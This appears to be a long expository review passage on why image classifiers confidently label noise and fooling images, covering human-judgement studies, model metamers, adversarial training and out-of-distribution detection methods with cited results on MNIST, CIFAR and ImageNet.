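A stronger measurement would include each unit's effect on the network's decision. In *Neuron Activation Coverage*, Liu, Tian and colleagues (2023) described units by both this effect and their activation, which let them largely separate familiar from unfamiliar inputs on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet.

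To test whether a network has detected frog parts in static, an experimenter would first need to find units that respond reliably to something specific in real photographs, such as frogs' eyes. Those units would then have to respond to the static, and switching them off would have to lower the frog logit more than switching off other, equally active units. Even then, the units might also respond to some texture that occurs in both eyes and static, so the experimenter should check what else activates them.

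## Are these images really meaningless to people?

Plain noise doesn't resemble the class a classifier assigns to it, but a fooling image might. A search might raise a network's confidence in "bagel" by producing an image that looks a little like a bagel.

### Guessing the machine's label

Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, showed people 48 of the CPPN images that Nguyen and colleagues had evolved to fool AlexNet. They explained that a machine had named each image and asked people to guess the name. In the simplest version, people chose between AlexNet's label for the image and a label picked at random from the other images. They chose AlexNet's label 74% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance.

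That choice can be easy for shallow reasons. "Bagel" suits an orange-yellow blob better than "pinwheel" does because bagels are roughly that colour. The next experiment therefore used AlexNet's second choice as the alternative, such as "pretzel" for the bagel image. People still favoured AlexNet's first choice, but less strongly. Two more groups chose from all 48 labels. One group guessed the machine's answer, and the other answered the question "What is this?"

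The task was reversed for static. People saw eight evolved images that look like coloured television static, along with one label, such as "robin", and five photographs of the object it named. They had to pick the evolved image that best matched the label.

Zhou and Firestone mostly reported how many people and how many images did better than chance. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, objected that these counts don't measure how much people agree with a network. With 48 images and 48 labels, guessing produces one match on average, so a person with two matches and 46 mismatches counts as agreeing. By their calculation, 45% of blindfolded participants would also count as agreeing. They used the original data to calculate the average agreement, which the table shows next to the original counts.

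| Task | Chance | Average agreement | People above chance | Images above chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet's label or a random one | 50% | 74% | 98% | 94% |
| AlexNet's first or second choice | 50% | 62% | 91% | 71% |
| Guess the machine's label from 48 | 2% | 10% | 88% | 79% |
| "What is this?", with 48 labels | 2% | 10% | 90% | 81% |
| Match static to a label, 8 images | 12.5% | 29% | 81% | 100% |

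None of the 335 people who chose from 48 labels agreed with AlexNet on even half of the images. Agreement also varied greatly from image to image. The image labelled "chainlink fence" does look like a chain-link fence, so it isn't a rubbish-class input. For 21 of the 48 images, Dujmović and colleagues found agreement at or below chance.

The averages are close to what we would expect if people ruled out most labels by colour and shape and then guessed. Suppose 21 images give no clue, and each of the other 27 lets people narrow the 48 labels to six that include AlexNet's. People would then agree with AlexNet on 10% of images when choosing from all 48 labels, and on 75% when choosing between AlexNet's label and a random one. But people preferred AlexNet's label to a random one for 45 of the 48 images, so this model is a little too simple, and some of the 21 must have offered a faint clue.

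### Harder choices and new static

Dujmović and colleagues then ran five experiments of their own. In the first, people chose among four labels for each of ten CPPN images. They agreed with the network 49.8% of the time when the three alternatives were random, but only 28.5% of the time when the alternatives shared a visible feature with the image. Guessing would give 25%. One image, which contained a fluorescent orange curve, was labelled "volcano" by the network, and the similar alternatives were "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp". The network was more than 99% confident in "volcano" even though it could have chosen any of those three. The experimenters used their own judgement to select the similar labels, so the result shows how far agreement can fall but doesn't establish how low it typically is.

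The choice of image mattered as much as the choice of labels. Nguyen and colleagues had evolved five images per class, and a separate group of people picked the most and least convincing in each class. Agreement was well above chance for the most convincing images and below chance for the least convincing, although the network was equally confident in both.

In the two experiments that included static, people did no better than chance with it overall. In one, they matched evolved MNIST static to digits. For the other, Dujmović and colleagues made new static by starting from random pixels and following the gradient of AlexNet or ResNet-18 towards an ImageNet class. People saw three of these images and chose the one that best fitted the target class. No single image in this second experiment did significantly better than chance.

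This differs from the 29% agreement Zhou and Firestone found with their static, perhaps because the two groups used different kinds of static. Zhou and Firestone noted that their evolved images often contain a small "object" near the centre, visible on very close inspection. A gradient attack can spread faint changes over the whole image. Static made with gradients, which most research on targeted attacks uses, is therefore the better example of an image that means nothing to people.

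The last experiment used 20 images that at least nine of ten networks labelled the same way. People still agreed with the networks less often than chance when the alternatives were similar. So people mostly didn't respond to whatever the networks had in common.

The two groups disagree mainly about what counts as a meaningful similarity. Zhou and Firestone doubted that people could name most of the images without a list of labels. They compared the images to a cloud that looks like a dog without appearing to be one. They considered a forced choice a fair comparison because a classifier also has to pick from a fixed list. Dujmović and colleagues replied that the visible features only let people narrow an image down to a group of categories, while the network picks one category out of a thousand.

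Neither group's tasks let people answer "none of these". An image can look more like a bagel than a pinwheel and still be rubbish, so agreement above chance doesn't show that the image belongs to the class. A direct test of the rubbish-class definition would add that option and count how often people choose it.

### Real cues that look like nonsense

An image can also contain real evidence about its class that people can't use. Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) investigated this in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* by blanking out most of the pixels in CIFAR-10 photographs, one at a time, always choosing the pixel whose removal least reduced the network's confidence in its answer. On average, fewer than 5% of the pixels, or about 50 out of 1,024, were enough for 99% confidence.

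Four people tried to classify 100 photographs reduced to 5% of their pixels. They got 19% right, compared with about 94% for people on complete photographs. Carter and colleagues suspected that even this small advantage over guessing came from colour, since blue suggests an airplane, a ship or a bird.

They then trained new networks only on the reduced photographs and tested them on test photographs reduced in the same way. The table gives the test accuracy and the results for networks trained on a random 5% of the pixels.

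| Network | Trained and tested on full photographs | Trained and tested on the selected 5% | Trained and tested on a random 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 92.5% | 92.5% | 50.3% |
| ResNet-18 | 95.2% | 95.0% | 51.3% |
| VGG16 | 93.7% | 92.6% | 53.7% |

Carter and colleagues concluded that the selected pixels contain real statistical patterns in the dataset, which also hold for new photographs. They use the term "overinterpretation" for cases where a classifier finds strong evidence for a class in pixels that mean nothing to people. On ImageNet, the pixels that were enough for a confident classification were often near the border of the image. In one photograph of a pizza, these pixels mostly showed the shape of the plate and the table behind it.

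The results for selected pixels probably overstate how meaningful those pixels are. The original network saw each complete test photograph, and the procedure kept the pixels that best supported that network's answer. A new network could therefore learn to infer the answer from the positions of the kept pixels, which would explain why the new networks were almost exactly as accurate as the original ones. This resembles the objection that learning from attacked images is a form of distillation.

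Randomly chosen pixels avoid this problem because no network selected them. Networks trained on them were still right about half the time, five times the rate for guessing, so about 50 scattered pixels do contain information about the class. Using that information takes training, however. Networks trained only on complete photographs scored 10% on the random pixels, the same as guessing, and the people in the study had no training on reduced photographs either.

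A pattern can therefore be meaningless to a person and still be a real cue in the dataset, which complicates the use of noise as a probe. If green specks in certain positions are more common in frog photographs than in others, a network that labels noise "frog" may be applying a rule that works well on CIFAR-10. The class it assigns to noise most often would then reflect the training images, as well as chance features of the weights and the way the noise was sampled.

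The cues also differ between networks. When the test photographs were reduced to the pixels selected for one ResNet-18, that network classified 94.8% of them correctly, but a second ResNet-18, trained from a different random start, classified only 25.8% correctly. Many different sets of cues seem to be enough for high accuracy on CIFAR-10, and training doesn't determine which set a network will use.

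### Noise that matches a photograph inside the network

A fooling image only has to produce the right output. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) set a stricter requirement. They optimised noise until its activations at a chosen layer of the network almost matched those of a real photograph. The resulting image, which differs from the photograph, is called a model metamer.

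The procedure has three steps:

1. Run a photograph through the network and record the activations a at the chosen layer.
2. Run white noise through the network to get its activations a′ at the same layer.
3. Adjust the noise by gradient descent to reduce (length of a′ − a) / (length of a).

Once the activations match at one layer, they match at every later layer, including the output. Earlier layers can still respond quite differently to the two images.

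Feather and colleagues tested ten networks trained to recognise objects. People sorted photographs and metamers into 16 categories, where guessing would be right 6% of the time. Metamers from the early layers generally still looked like the original photograph, and people recognised them. People did worse on metamers from later layers and were close to chance on those from the last layers, many of which looked like noise. The networks still classified the metamers as accurately as the photographs. People's answers for the late layers had no reliable pattern, so they weren't consistently mistaking the images for a particular wrong category.

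These results show that an image can have nearly the same feature vector as a photo of a real elephant and still mean nothing to people. This is partly because a feature vector has far fewer numbers than the image has pixel values, so the search can match the vector and still leave much of the original noise in place. But an early layer often has more activations than the image has pixel values, so matching those activations comes close to reproducing the elephant photo.

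This can't be the whole explanation, because adversarial training, in which a network learns to classify pictures altered to fool it, made a ResNet-50's metamers easier for people to recognise without changing the number of features. Training with random changes of the same size didn't have this effect. Even after adversarial training, people recognised late-layer metamers less often than photographs.

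Other networks also had trouble recognising a network's late-layer metamers, and they tended to recognise the same ones people did. Feather and colleagues inferred that each network is insensitive to some differences between images that the task doesn't require it to ignore, and that these differences vary from network to network. If so, an image made to match a photograph in several networks at once should be easier to recognise. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (Lukas, Mueller and colleagues, 2025) found this for a group of four convolutional networks, but not for a group of four ordinary vision transformers. The study evaluated the images with other networks and measures of image quality, so the result still needs to be tested with people.

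### Why robust networks produce recognisable pictures

The same targeted attack that yields static on an ordinary network can produce a recognisable picture on an adversarially trained one. Adversarial training minimises the average, over the training pictures, of

the largest value of L(x + δ, y) for any allowed change δ

where L is the training error for picture x with label y. The allowed changes are usually too small for people to notice.

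In *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) explain that adversarial training prevents the network from relying on features that people can't see. Suppose zebras differ from horses by 10 units of stripes and by 0.2 units of a faint pixel pattern. Either difference identifies the animal perfectly in the training pictures, so an ordinary network can use the faint one. But an attacker who may change a picture by 0.5 units can add the entire faint pattern to a horse and only a twentieth of the stripes. Adversarial training therefore makes the faint pattern unreliable for telling the animals apart, and a later attack has to add visible stripes to get the label "zebra".

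This account isn't settled. One view is that adversarial training teaches a network more high-level features. *MAGIC* (2022) contrasts this with a conjecture that the training keeps the network's gradients close to the directions in which real images vary.

Santurkar and colleagues used a robust ResNet-50 to generate varied and fairly realistic pictures of ImageNet classes, even though the model classified only 45% of photographs correctly. But they drew each starting image from a normal distribution fitted to photographs of the target class, so the target's typical colours and coarse layout were already present. Feather and colleagues' metamers are better evidence on this point because they started from white noise.

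Fort and Lakshminarayanan started from a uniform grey image and took 400 gradient steps towards a CIFAR-100 class. An ordinary ResNet-152 produced patterns that looked like noise, and a leading adversarially trained network produced suggestive shapes. Their own network, which had no adversarial training, produced recognisable pictures of apples and other classes. It receives each picture at four resolutions at once, with added noise and small shifts, and combines predictions from several layers.

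They proposed that a network whose attacks look meaningful to people will also resist attacks, and reported that their best version without adversarial training still classified about 72% of attacked CIFAR-10 pictures correctly. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) retested the method with the published code in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*. Under a standard set of attacks, accuracy was 62% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100. Stronger attacks that allowed for the network's randomness and its way of combining layers reduced accuracy to 11% and 14%. The network's gradients still produced interpretable images, so such images don't prove that a network is robust.

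The way an attacker represents the image can also make the result recognisable. Fort and Lakshminarayanan attacked ordinary ImageNet classifiers with a sum of patterns at every resolution from 1 by 1 to 224 by 224:

P = P_1 + P_2 + … + P_224, with each pattern enlarged to full size

In a coarse pattern, each value controls a block of pixels, and its gradient is roughly the sum of the gradients in that block. Gradients that alternate in sign from pixel to pixel cancel, so the search favours broad shapes over fine static. When the search also used random shifts and noise and attacked seven classifiers together, the images looked like their target classes. Those classifiers had no special defence, so a network may have learned something recognisable about a class even when a targeted attack on it ends in static.

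The multi-resolution network probably benefits from a similar effect, because the gradient reaches the pixels partly through the network's coarse copies of the picture. This would explain why the network can produce recognisable pictures but is still easy to attack.

### Do robust networks use the same features as people?

Among 25 adversarially trained networks, Feather and colleagues found no significant correlation between a network's robustness and how well people recognised its late-layer metamers. Carter and colleagues also found meaningless sets of pixels that were enough to produce a confident answer from a robust CIFAR-10 network. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) draws a similar conclusion, as its title indicates.

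People and ordinary networks also differ on real photographs. *Behavioral differences between humans and machines arise early in visual processing* describes earlier studies in which the two misclassified strikingly different pictures. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) reports that when various features of the images were suppressed, the accuracy of people and a ResNet-50 differed significantly in every condition.

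People are, however, slightly sensitive to the faint patterns that affect networks. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues found that small adversarial changes to photographs also influence people's judgements (*Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, 2023). Someone who says an image contains nothing may still respond to it slightly, and a forced choice can reveal that response. This makes Dujmović and colleagues' result for gradient-made static more convincing, because people had to choose from only three images and still matched the static to its target no better than chance.

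## Can a classifier learn to reject noise?

The most direct way to make a classifier reject noise is to add a "none of these" class, with rubbish images as its training examples. Another way is to reject any input that the classifier labels with low confidence, and several methods train classifiers to have low confidence on unfamiliar inputs. Most of these approaches work on plain noise, but few work on noise that has been optimised to fool the classifier.

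### A class for rubbish

Training can teach a classifier to reject plain noise. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow and colleagues reported training a maxout network on MNIST until it made no errors on Gaussian noise while still classifying digits as well as before. But changing a noise input by one gradient-sign step could still make the network misclassify it.

An attack that changes each of the 784 pixels by 0.25 moves the input 7 units in one direction. Standard Gaussian noise has a standard deviation of only 1 in that direction, so it practically never lands where the attack does, and training on it gives the network practically no examples there.

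Nguyen and colleagues tested whether giving fooling images their own class in training would stop a network from being fooled. They evolved CPPN images to fool an MNIST network, added 6,000 of them to the training set as an eleventh class, trained a new network, and evolved new images to fool that one. They repeated the cycle, adding 1,000 images each time, until they had 15 networks. By then, fooling images made up about a quarter of the training set.

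The searches kept succeeding. Median confidence in the evolved images was 99.99% for the first network and 99.15% for the fifteenth. It fell to 73% for the fourth network and 76% for the seventh, but both times it rose back above 97% in the next round.

Retraining worked much better on ImageNet. Nguyen and colleagues added 9,000 fooling images as a 1,001st class, about seven times the size of an ordinary class. The retrained network's median confidence in newly evolved images was 11.7%, down from 88.1% before retraining. The researchers suspected that CPPN images are easier to tell apart from photographs than from handwritten digits.

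Another of their tests suggests that the network had learned the style of these images. On the website PicBreeder, people breed CPPN images by choosing the ones they like, and some of the results are recognisable. The retrained network put 45 of 70 of these recognisable images in the fooling class. The ImageNet experiment covered only one round of retraining, and the new attacks were again CPPN images. Static has a different style, so the extra class might not have caught it.

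In *Towards an Understanding of Neural Networks in Natural-Image Spaces*, Fan and Yezzi tested whether adding a class for random noise would help a CIFAR-10 classifier with ordinary photographs. They trained on 12 different selections of the training photographs, with and without five uniform noise images per photograph, and averaged 50 runs of each. The noise class raised accuracy in 11 of the 12 cases, by 0.2 to 4.7 percentage points. The classifier assigned at most about 5 in 10,000 test photographs to the noise class.

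Accuracy fell when the noise class instead contained solid-colour images or a mixture of Gaussian noises with different means and spreads. The experiment didn't test the networks on new noise, so it shows that a noise class need not reduce accuracy, but not that the networks learned to reject noise.

### A threshold on confidence

A classifier can reject inputs without any extra training if we accept its answer only when its confidence reaches a threshold. This works even if the classifier is confident about noise, as long as it is more confident about real pictures.

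Hendrycks and Gimpel tested a CIFAR-10 network on Gaussian noise in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* and found a mean confidence of 77%. For the mean to be that high, at least 54% of the noise inputs must have received confidence above 50%, so a 50% threshold would accept most of them. A higher threshold can still separate the noise from real photographs, because most photographs receive even higher confidence.

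Raising the threshold rejects more noise but also more real pictures, and the right balance depends on the use. Researchers usually avoid choosing one by reporting the AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". If C(x) is the confidence on input x, then

AUROC = probability that C(random test picture) > C(random noise input)

with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%. The 91% that Ray reported for clipped noise on CIFAR-10 was a score of this kind. The table gives Hendrycks and Gimpel's results.

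| Training data | Unfamiliar input | Mean confidence | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Gaussian noise | 91% | 90% |
| MNIST | Uniform noise | 83% | 99% |
| MNIST | Printed characters | 92% | 85% |
| CIFAR-10 | Gaussian noise | 77% | 97% |
| CIFAR-10 | Photographs of scenes | 72% | 95% |
| CIFAR-100 | Gaussian noise | 77% | 88% |
| CIFAR-100 | Photographs of scenes | 56% | 91% |

AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences. If every real picture got 99.9% confidence and every noise input got 99%, the AUROC would be 100%, although the classifier would be badly overconfident on noise. A good AUROC therefore means that some confidence threshold separates real pictures from noise well, but the confidence may still be misleading if read as a probability.

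### Training for low confidence on other pictures

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, added a second set of pictures to training and penalised the network for any answer on them other than an even split. For labelled pictures x with label y, and outliers x′, training minimises

average of [−log p_y(x)] + λ × average of [−(log p_1(x′) + … + log p_K(x′)) / K]

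With ten classes, the outlier term reaches its minimum of 2.30 when the classifier gives every class a probability of 10%. If one logit is 5 higher than the other nine, which are all equal, the classifier is 94% confident and the term is 4.56.

For the CIFAR networks, the outliers came from a collection of 80 million small web images, with the CIFAR pictures removed. Hendrycks and colleagues took networks that had already learned their classes and trained them for ten more passes through the data with λ = 0.5. The CIFAR-10 test error rose slightly, from 5.16% to 5.27%. The table shows the AUROC before and after for some of their tests. Tiny ImageNet contains small photographs from 200 ImageNet classes.

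| Training data | Unfamiliar input | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Gaussian noise | 94.7% | 99.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | Noise made only of −1s and 1s | 79.9% | 99.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 photographs | 87.9% | 93.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | Gaussian noise | 64.7% | 95.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 photographs | 75.4% | 75.7% |
| Tiny ImageNet | Gaussian noise | 33.7% | 76.5% |
| Tiny ImageNet | Photographs of other ImageNet classes | 72.8% | 97.9% |

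The CIFAR-10 network learned to separate noise from photographs almost perfectly, although the outliers it trained on were all real images. However, Hendrycks and colleagues did include uniform noise among the inputs they used to choose λ.

The improvement on CIFAR-10 is larger than it looks from the AUROC. When set to catch 95% of the Gaussian noise, the original network also rejected 14.4% of real photographs, while the retrained one rejected 0.7%. If one input in 100 were noise, noise would make up about 6% of the original network's rejections and 58% of the retrained network's.

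On Tiny ImageNet, the original network was more confident on noise than on a real photograph about two times out of three. Outlier exposure raised the AUROC only to 76.5%, partly because Hendrycks and colleagues used the largest probability as the score. When they instead scored each input by how far all 200 probabilities were from an even split, the same retrained network reached an AUROC of 97.1%.

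They also tested a network with a separate yes-or-no output for each class. After outlier exposure, it averaged 97.1% over the CIFAR-10 tests, slightly below the 97.8% for softmax. Networks with a reject class also did worse than softmax. The separate outputs brought no advantage here, even though ten outputs near zero can represent "none of these" more clearly than a softmax spread evenly over the classes.

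The choice of outliers had a larger effect. When the outliers were training photographs with added noise, the network quickly memorised the noise pattern and got no better at detecting anything else. More varied outliers helped up to a point. When CIFAR-100 photographs were the outliers for a CIFAR-10 network, going from 10 classes to 30 clearly improved detection, but adding more classes barely did.

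### Training on attacked noise

Hein and colleagues used noise itself as the outliers. They made half of it by shuffling the pixels of training pictures and the other half from uniform noise, then blurred it and stretched its contrast. In the simpler of their two methods, the network minimises

average of [−log p_y(x)] + λ × average of [log C(z)]

where z is a noise input and λ = 1. With ten classes, C(z) is lowest at 10%.

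Their second method applies adversarial training to noise. It replaces log C(z) with

the largest value of log C(u) for any u within 0.3 of z in every pixel

Pixel values range from 0 to 1. Each training step uses 40 gradient steps to search for the noise that makes the network most confident, then trains the network to be less confident on it. The final test used 200 gradient steps. The table gives mean confidence.

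| Training | MNIST, plain noise | MNIST, attacked noise | CIFAR-10, plain noise | CIFAR-10, attacked noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 46% | 100% | 83% | 100% |
| With plain noise | 10% | 10% | 10% | 98.5% |
| With attacked noise | 10% | 16% | 10% | 11% |

On CIFAR-10, training on plain noise taught the classifier to reject plain noise but gave almost no protection against an attack. Training on attacked noise protected against both and gave a slightly lower test error than ordinary training (8.44% compared with 8.87%).

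The MNIST network trained on plain noise resisted the attack too, unlike Goodfellow and colleagues' maxout network. The two experiments used different networks and different noise, and either could explain the different results. The attack may also have stalled. If every unit in some layer outputs zero, the gradient is zero and the search has no direction to follow, even if there is a nearby input that the network would classify confidently.

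Hein and colleagues also tested these networks on brightened and clipped noise, which differs from the training noise. Ordinary networks assigned more than 95% confidence to nearly all of those images. Training on attacked noise reduced that share to zero for MNIST and 3.4% for CIFAR-10, but only to 50.2% for a network trained on house numbers. The protection therefore extends beyond the training noise, but not reliably.

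### Upper limits on confidence

Two methods put an upper limit on a classifier's confidence across a whole neighbourhood of inputs. A failed attack can't give that guarantee, because it may have missed nearby noise that the classifier labels with high confidence.

Meinke and Hein (2019), in *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know*, changed the output of the classifier. Alongside the network, they trained two density models, which estimate how common an input x is among the training pictures, d_in(x), and among outliers, d_out(x). If the network's own softmax gives class k the probability s_k(x), the final probability is

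p_k(x) = [d_in(x) s_k(x) + d_out(x) / K] / [d_in(x) + d_out(x)]

for the setting they used. Where the input looks much more like training data, this is close to the network's own answer. Where it looks much more like an outlier, every class gets about 1/K. The class with the highest probability doesn't change, so accuracy on real pictures is the same as the network's own.

Each density is a sum of 100 Gaussian bumps. If all the outlier bumps are wider than all the training bumps, d_out fades more slowly with distance and eventually dominates. Far from the data, the confidence must therefore approach 1/K, even if the network's own confidence approaches 100%. With b = d_in(x) / d_out(x), the confidence is at most

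(b + 1/K) / (b + 1)

For ten classes and b = 0.01, that is 10.9%. To cover every input within a distance R of x, Meinke and Hein calculated b as if each training bump were R closer and each outlier bump R farther away.

They then searched for confident inputs around uniform noise, in regions where their own model's confidence could not exceed 11% with ten classes. Every other detection method they tested failed on at least one dataset, meaning the search found an input that the method scored as more familiar than the median test picture.

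Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*, calculated limits for an ordinary ReLU network by following a range of possible values through each layer. Suppose a unit has weights 2 and −1, and each of its inputs lies between 0.4 and 0.6. Its output must lie between 2 × 0.4 − 0.6 = 0.2 and 2 × 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.8. In general,

upper limit = ReLU(positive weights × upper limits of inputs + negative weights × lower limits of inputs + constant)

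At the last layer, this gives an upper limit D_kl on how far logit k can lead logit l. The confidence can then be no higher than

the largest value over k of 1 / [exp(−D_k1) + … + exp(−D_kK)]

If no logit in a ten-class network exceeds another by more than 1, the network's confidence is at most 23%. Training reduces the largest difference between logits, D, by adding log(D²/2 + 1) to the training loss for each outlier. The logarithm limits the penalty early in training, when D can be very large.

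The limits are loose because they allow for every unit taking its worst value at once, even if no single input could cause that. For networks trained without this penalty, the limits were too loose to guarantee anything.

Bitterwolf and colleagues compared the methods on CIFAR-10, using web images as outliers for all of them. Attacks could change each pixel value by at most 0.01, which is hardly visible. In the table, "guaranteed" is the AUROC calculated from the upper limits, so no attack of that size can reduce the AUROC below this value.

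| Training | Attacked uniform noise | Guaranteed, noise | CIFAR-100 photographs | Attacked photographs | Guaranteed, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 56% | 0% | 84% | 13% | 0% |
| Outlier exposure | 76% | 0% | 92% | 11% | 0% |
| Attacked outliers | 99% | 0% | 91% | 75% | 0% |
| Meinke and Hein | 100% | 0% | 93% | 23% | 0% |
| Limits on 80% of outliers | 95% | 95% | 86% | 48% | 42% |
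| Limits on all outliers | 99% | 99% | 70% | 55% | 54% |

Meinke and Hein's guarantee does not apply here because it covers neighbourhoods defined by a different measure of distance. Their model still withstood every attack on noise, but most attacks on photographs succeeded.

Applying the penalty to every outlier made the CIFAR-10 network worse at recognising unattacked photographs. The outliers are web images, and some show CIFAR-10's own classes, so lowering confidence on all of them also lowers it on real test photographs. Bitterwolf and colleagues therefore applied the penalty only to the 80% of outliers with the lowest limits on confidence in each batch. That network classified 90.1% of CIFAR-10 test photographs correctly, the same as a network with ordinary training.

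These guarantees are strong for noise but weak for CIFAR-100 photographs, since 42% is below the 50% that guessing gives and 54% is barely above it.

On MNIST, the fully penalised network had a mean confidence of 98% on digits and 27% on handwritten letters, which it had never seen. With outlier exposure, mean confidence on letters was 88%. But when attacks could change pixels by up to 0.3, the fully penalised network's guaranteed AUROC was only 3% for letters, compared with 100% for uniform noise.

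A follow-up, *Provably Robust Detection of Out-of-distribution Data (almost) for free* (2021), aimed to combine such guarantees with the accuracy and ordinary detection performance of outlier exposure.

### Dense associative memories

Some models reject many rubbish images without any outliers in training. One family, the dense associative memory, appears in Krotov and Hopfield's *Dense Associative Memory is Robust to Adversarial Inputs*. Their MNIST model stores 2,000 patterns, called memories, which it learns during training. It compares an input with every memory and adds up the evidence for each class using

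F(m) = m^n if m is positive, and 0 otherwise

where m mainly measures how well the input matches a memory.

The power n controls how much a strong match outweighs a weak one. At n = 2, a match half as strong contributes a quarter as much, so many partial matches can add up to a confident answer. At n = 30, it contributes about a billionth as much, so only a very close match counts. As n increases, the memories change from fragments shared by several digits to patterns that look like complete digits. The test error stays between 1.4% and 1.8%.

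Krotov and Hopfield started from faint Gaussian noise and followed the gradient towards each digit. This produced speckled rubbish with n = 2 or 3 and recognisable digits with n = 20 or 30. The model with n = 2 classified its own rubbish images with 98.5% confidence on average, but the models with n = 20 and n = 30 classified the same images with about 10% confidence.

The low confidence probably depends on keeping pixels within their valid range. A radial unit responds less as an input moves away from its center, but in these models a brighter input matches the memories more strongly, and the 30th power magnifies the increase. I expect static scaled far beyond valid pixel values to get a confident answer again. Within the valid range, rubbish may not match any memory well enough to produce one.

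Krotov and Hopfield suggested using a high-power model as a filter in front of a more accurate network. They tested only fully connected models on MNIST, where complete digits make reasonable templates. Photographs of frogs vary far more in position and pose, so it is unclear whether this approach would work on CIFAR-10.

### Does success on static carry over to meaningful pictures?

Hein and colleagues' networks provide a direct test because noise was the only unfamiliar input in their training. The table gives the AUROC for CIFAR-10.

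| Unfamiliar input | Ordinary training | With plain noise | With attacked noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| House numbers | 85% | 98% | 98% |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 86% | 85% | 85% |
| Photographs of classrooms | 87% | 86% | 86% |

Classifiers that detected noise perfectly were also much better at detecting house numbers, but no better at detecting photographs of other objects or of classrooms. The pattern was similar on MNIST, where training on attacked noise reduced mean confidence from 65% to 24% on clothing, but only from 82% to 75% on handwritten letters. The training seems to help with pictures that differ from the training data in simple ways, but to help little or not at all with those that have the same kinds of strokes or textures.

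Models that estimate how probable a picture is can fail even worse. Nguyen and colleagues had hoped that such models would be harder to fool, because they could assign fooling images a low probability. Hendrycks and colleagues tested PixelCNN++, which estimates a picture's probability one pixel at a time. After training on CIFAR-10, it separated Gaussian noise from photographs with an AUROC of 100%. For pictures of house numbers the AUROC was 16%, so it usually rated a house number as more probable than a CIFAR-10 photograph.

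A classifier that learns to reject unfamiliar photographs won't necessarily reject noise either. After outlier exposure, the Tiny ImageNet network scored 97.9% at detecting photographs of other classes but 76.5% at detecting Gaussian noise, using the same confidence measure. In another experiment, Hendrycks and colleagues gave difficult outliers more weight in training, which improved detection of the hardest unfamiliar inputs but made detection of noise slightly worse.

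Static is also easy to recognise without a classifier. Neighbouring pixels in photographs usually have similar values, but in static they are independent. A CIFAR-sized channel has 992 pairs of horizontal neighbours, so their measured correlation in static will nearly always be within 0.1 of zero. A program that checks only this correlation would reject nearly all static and accept most photographs, but it would be useless for rejecting photographs of unfamiliar animals.

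Tests by Müller and Hein and by Ray showed that recent detectors do well on noise, and the current dispute is mostly about meaningful pictures. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that the common methods measure the wrong thing. Confidence measures how clearly the network's output favors one class, but a blurred photograph of a cat can be hard to tell from a dog and still belong to one of the classes. Feature distance measures how unusual the network's representation of an input is, which doesn't establish that the input comes from outside the training classes.

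Li and colleagues conclude that some errors are unavoidable with these methods, and that larger models, more data and outlier exposure don't remove the underlying mismatch. They also find fundamental limits in models that estimate how common an input is.

The mismatch matters little for static, which is so unlike a photograph that even a poor measure can separate the two, but it matters a great deal for pickup trucks, which CIFAR-10 excludes and CIFAR-100 includes as a class. Because pickups resemble trucks and cars, a CIFAR-10 network can be expected to give them similar features and classify them as "truck" with high confidence. Neither score then shows that the dataset excludes pickups. Outlier exposure can still help in practice, as the rise from 87.9% to 93.3% on CIFAR-100 photographs shows, but only if the network learns from the outliers which images the dataset excludes.
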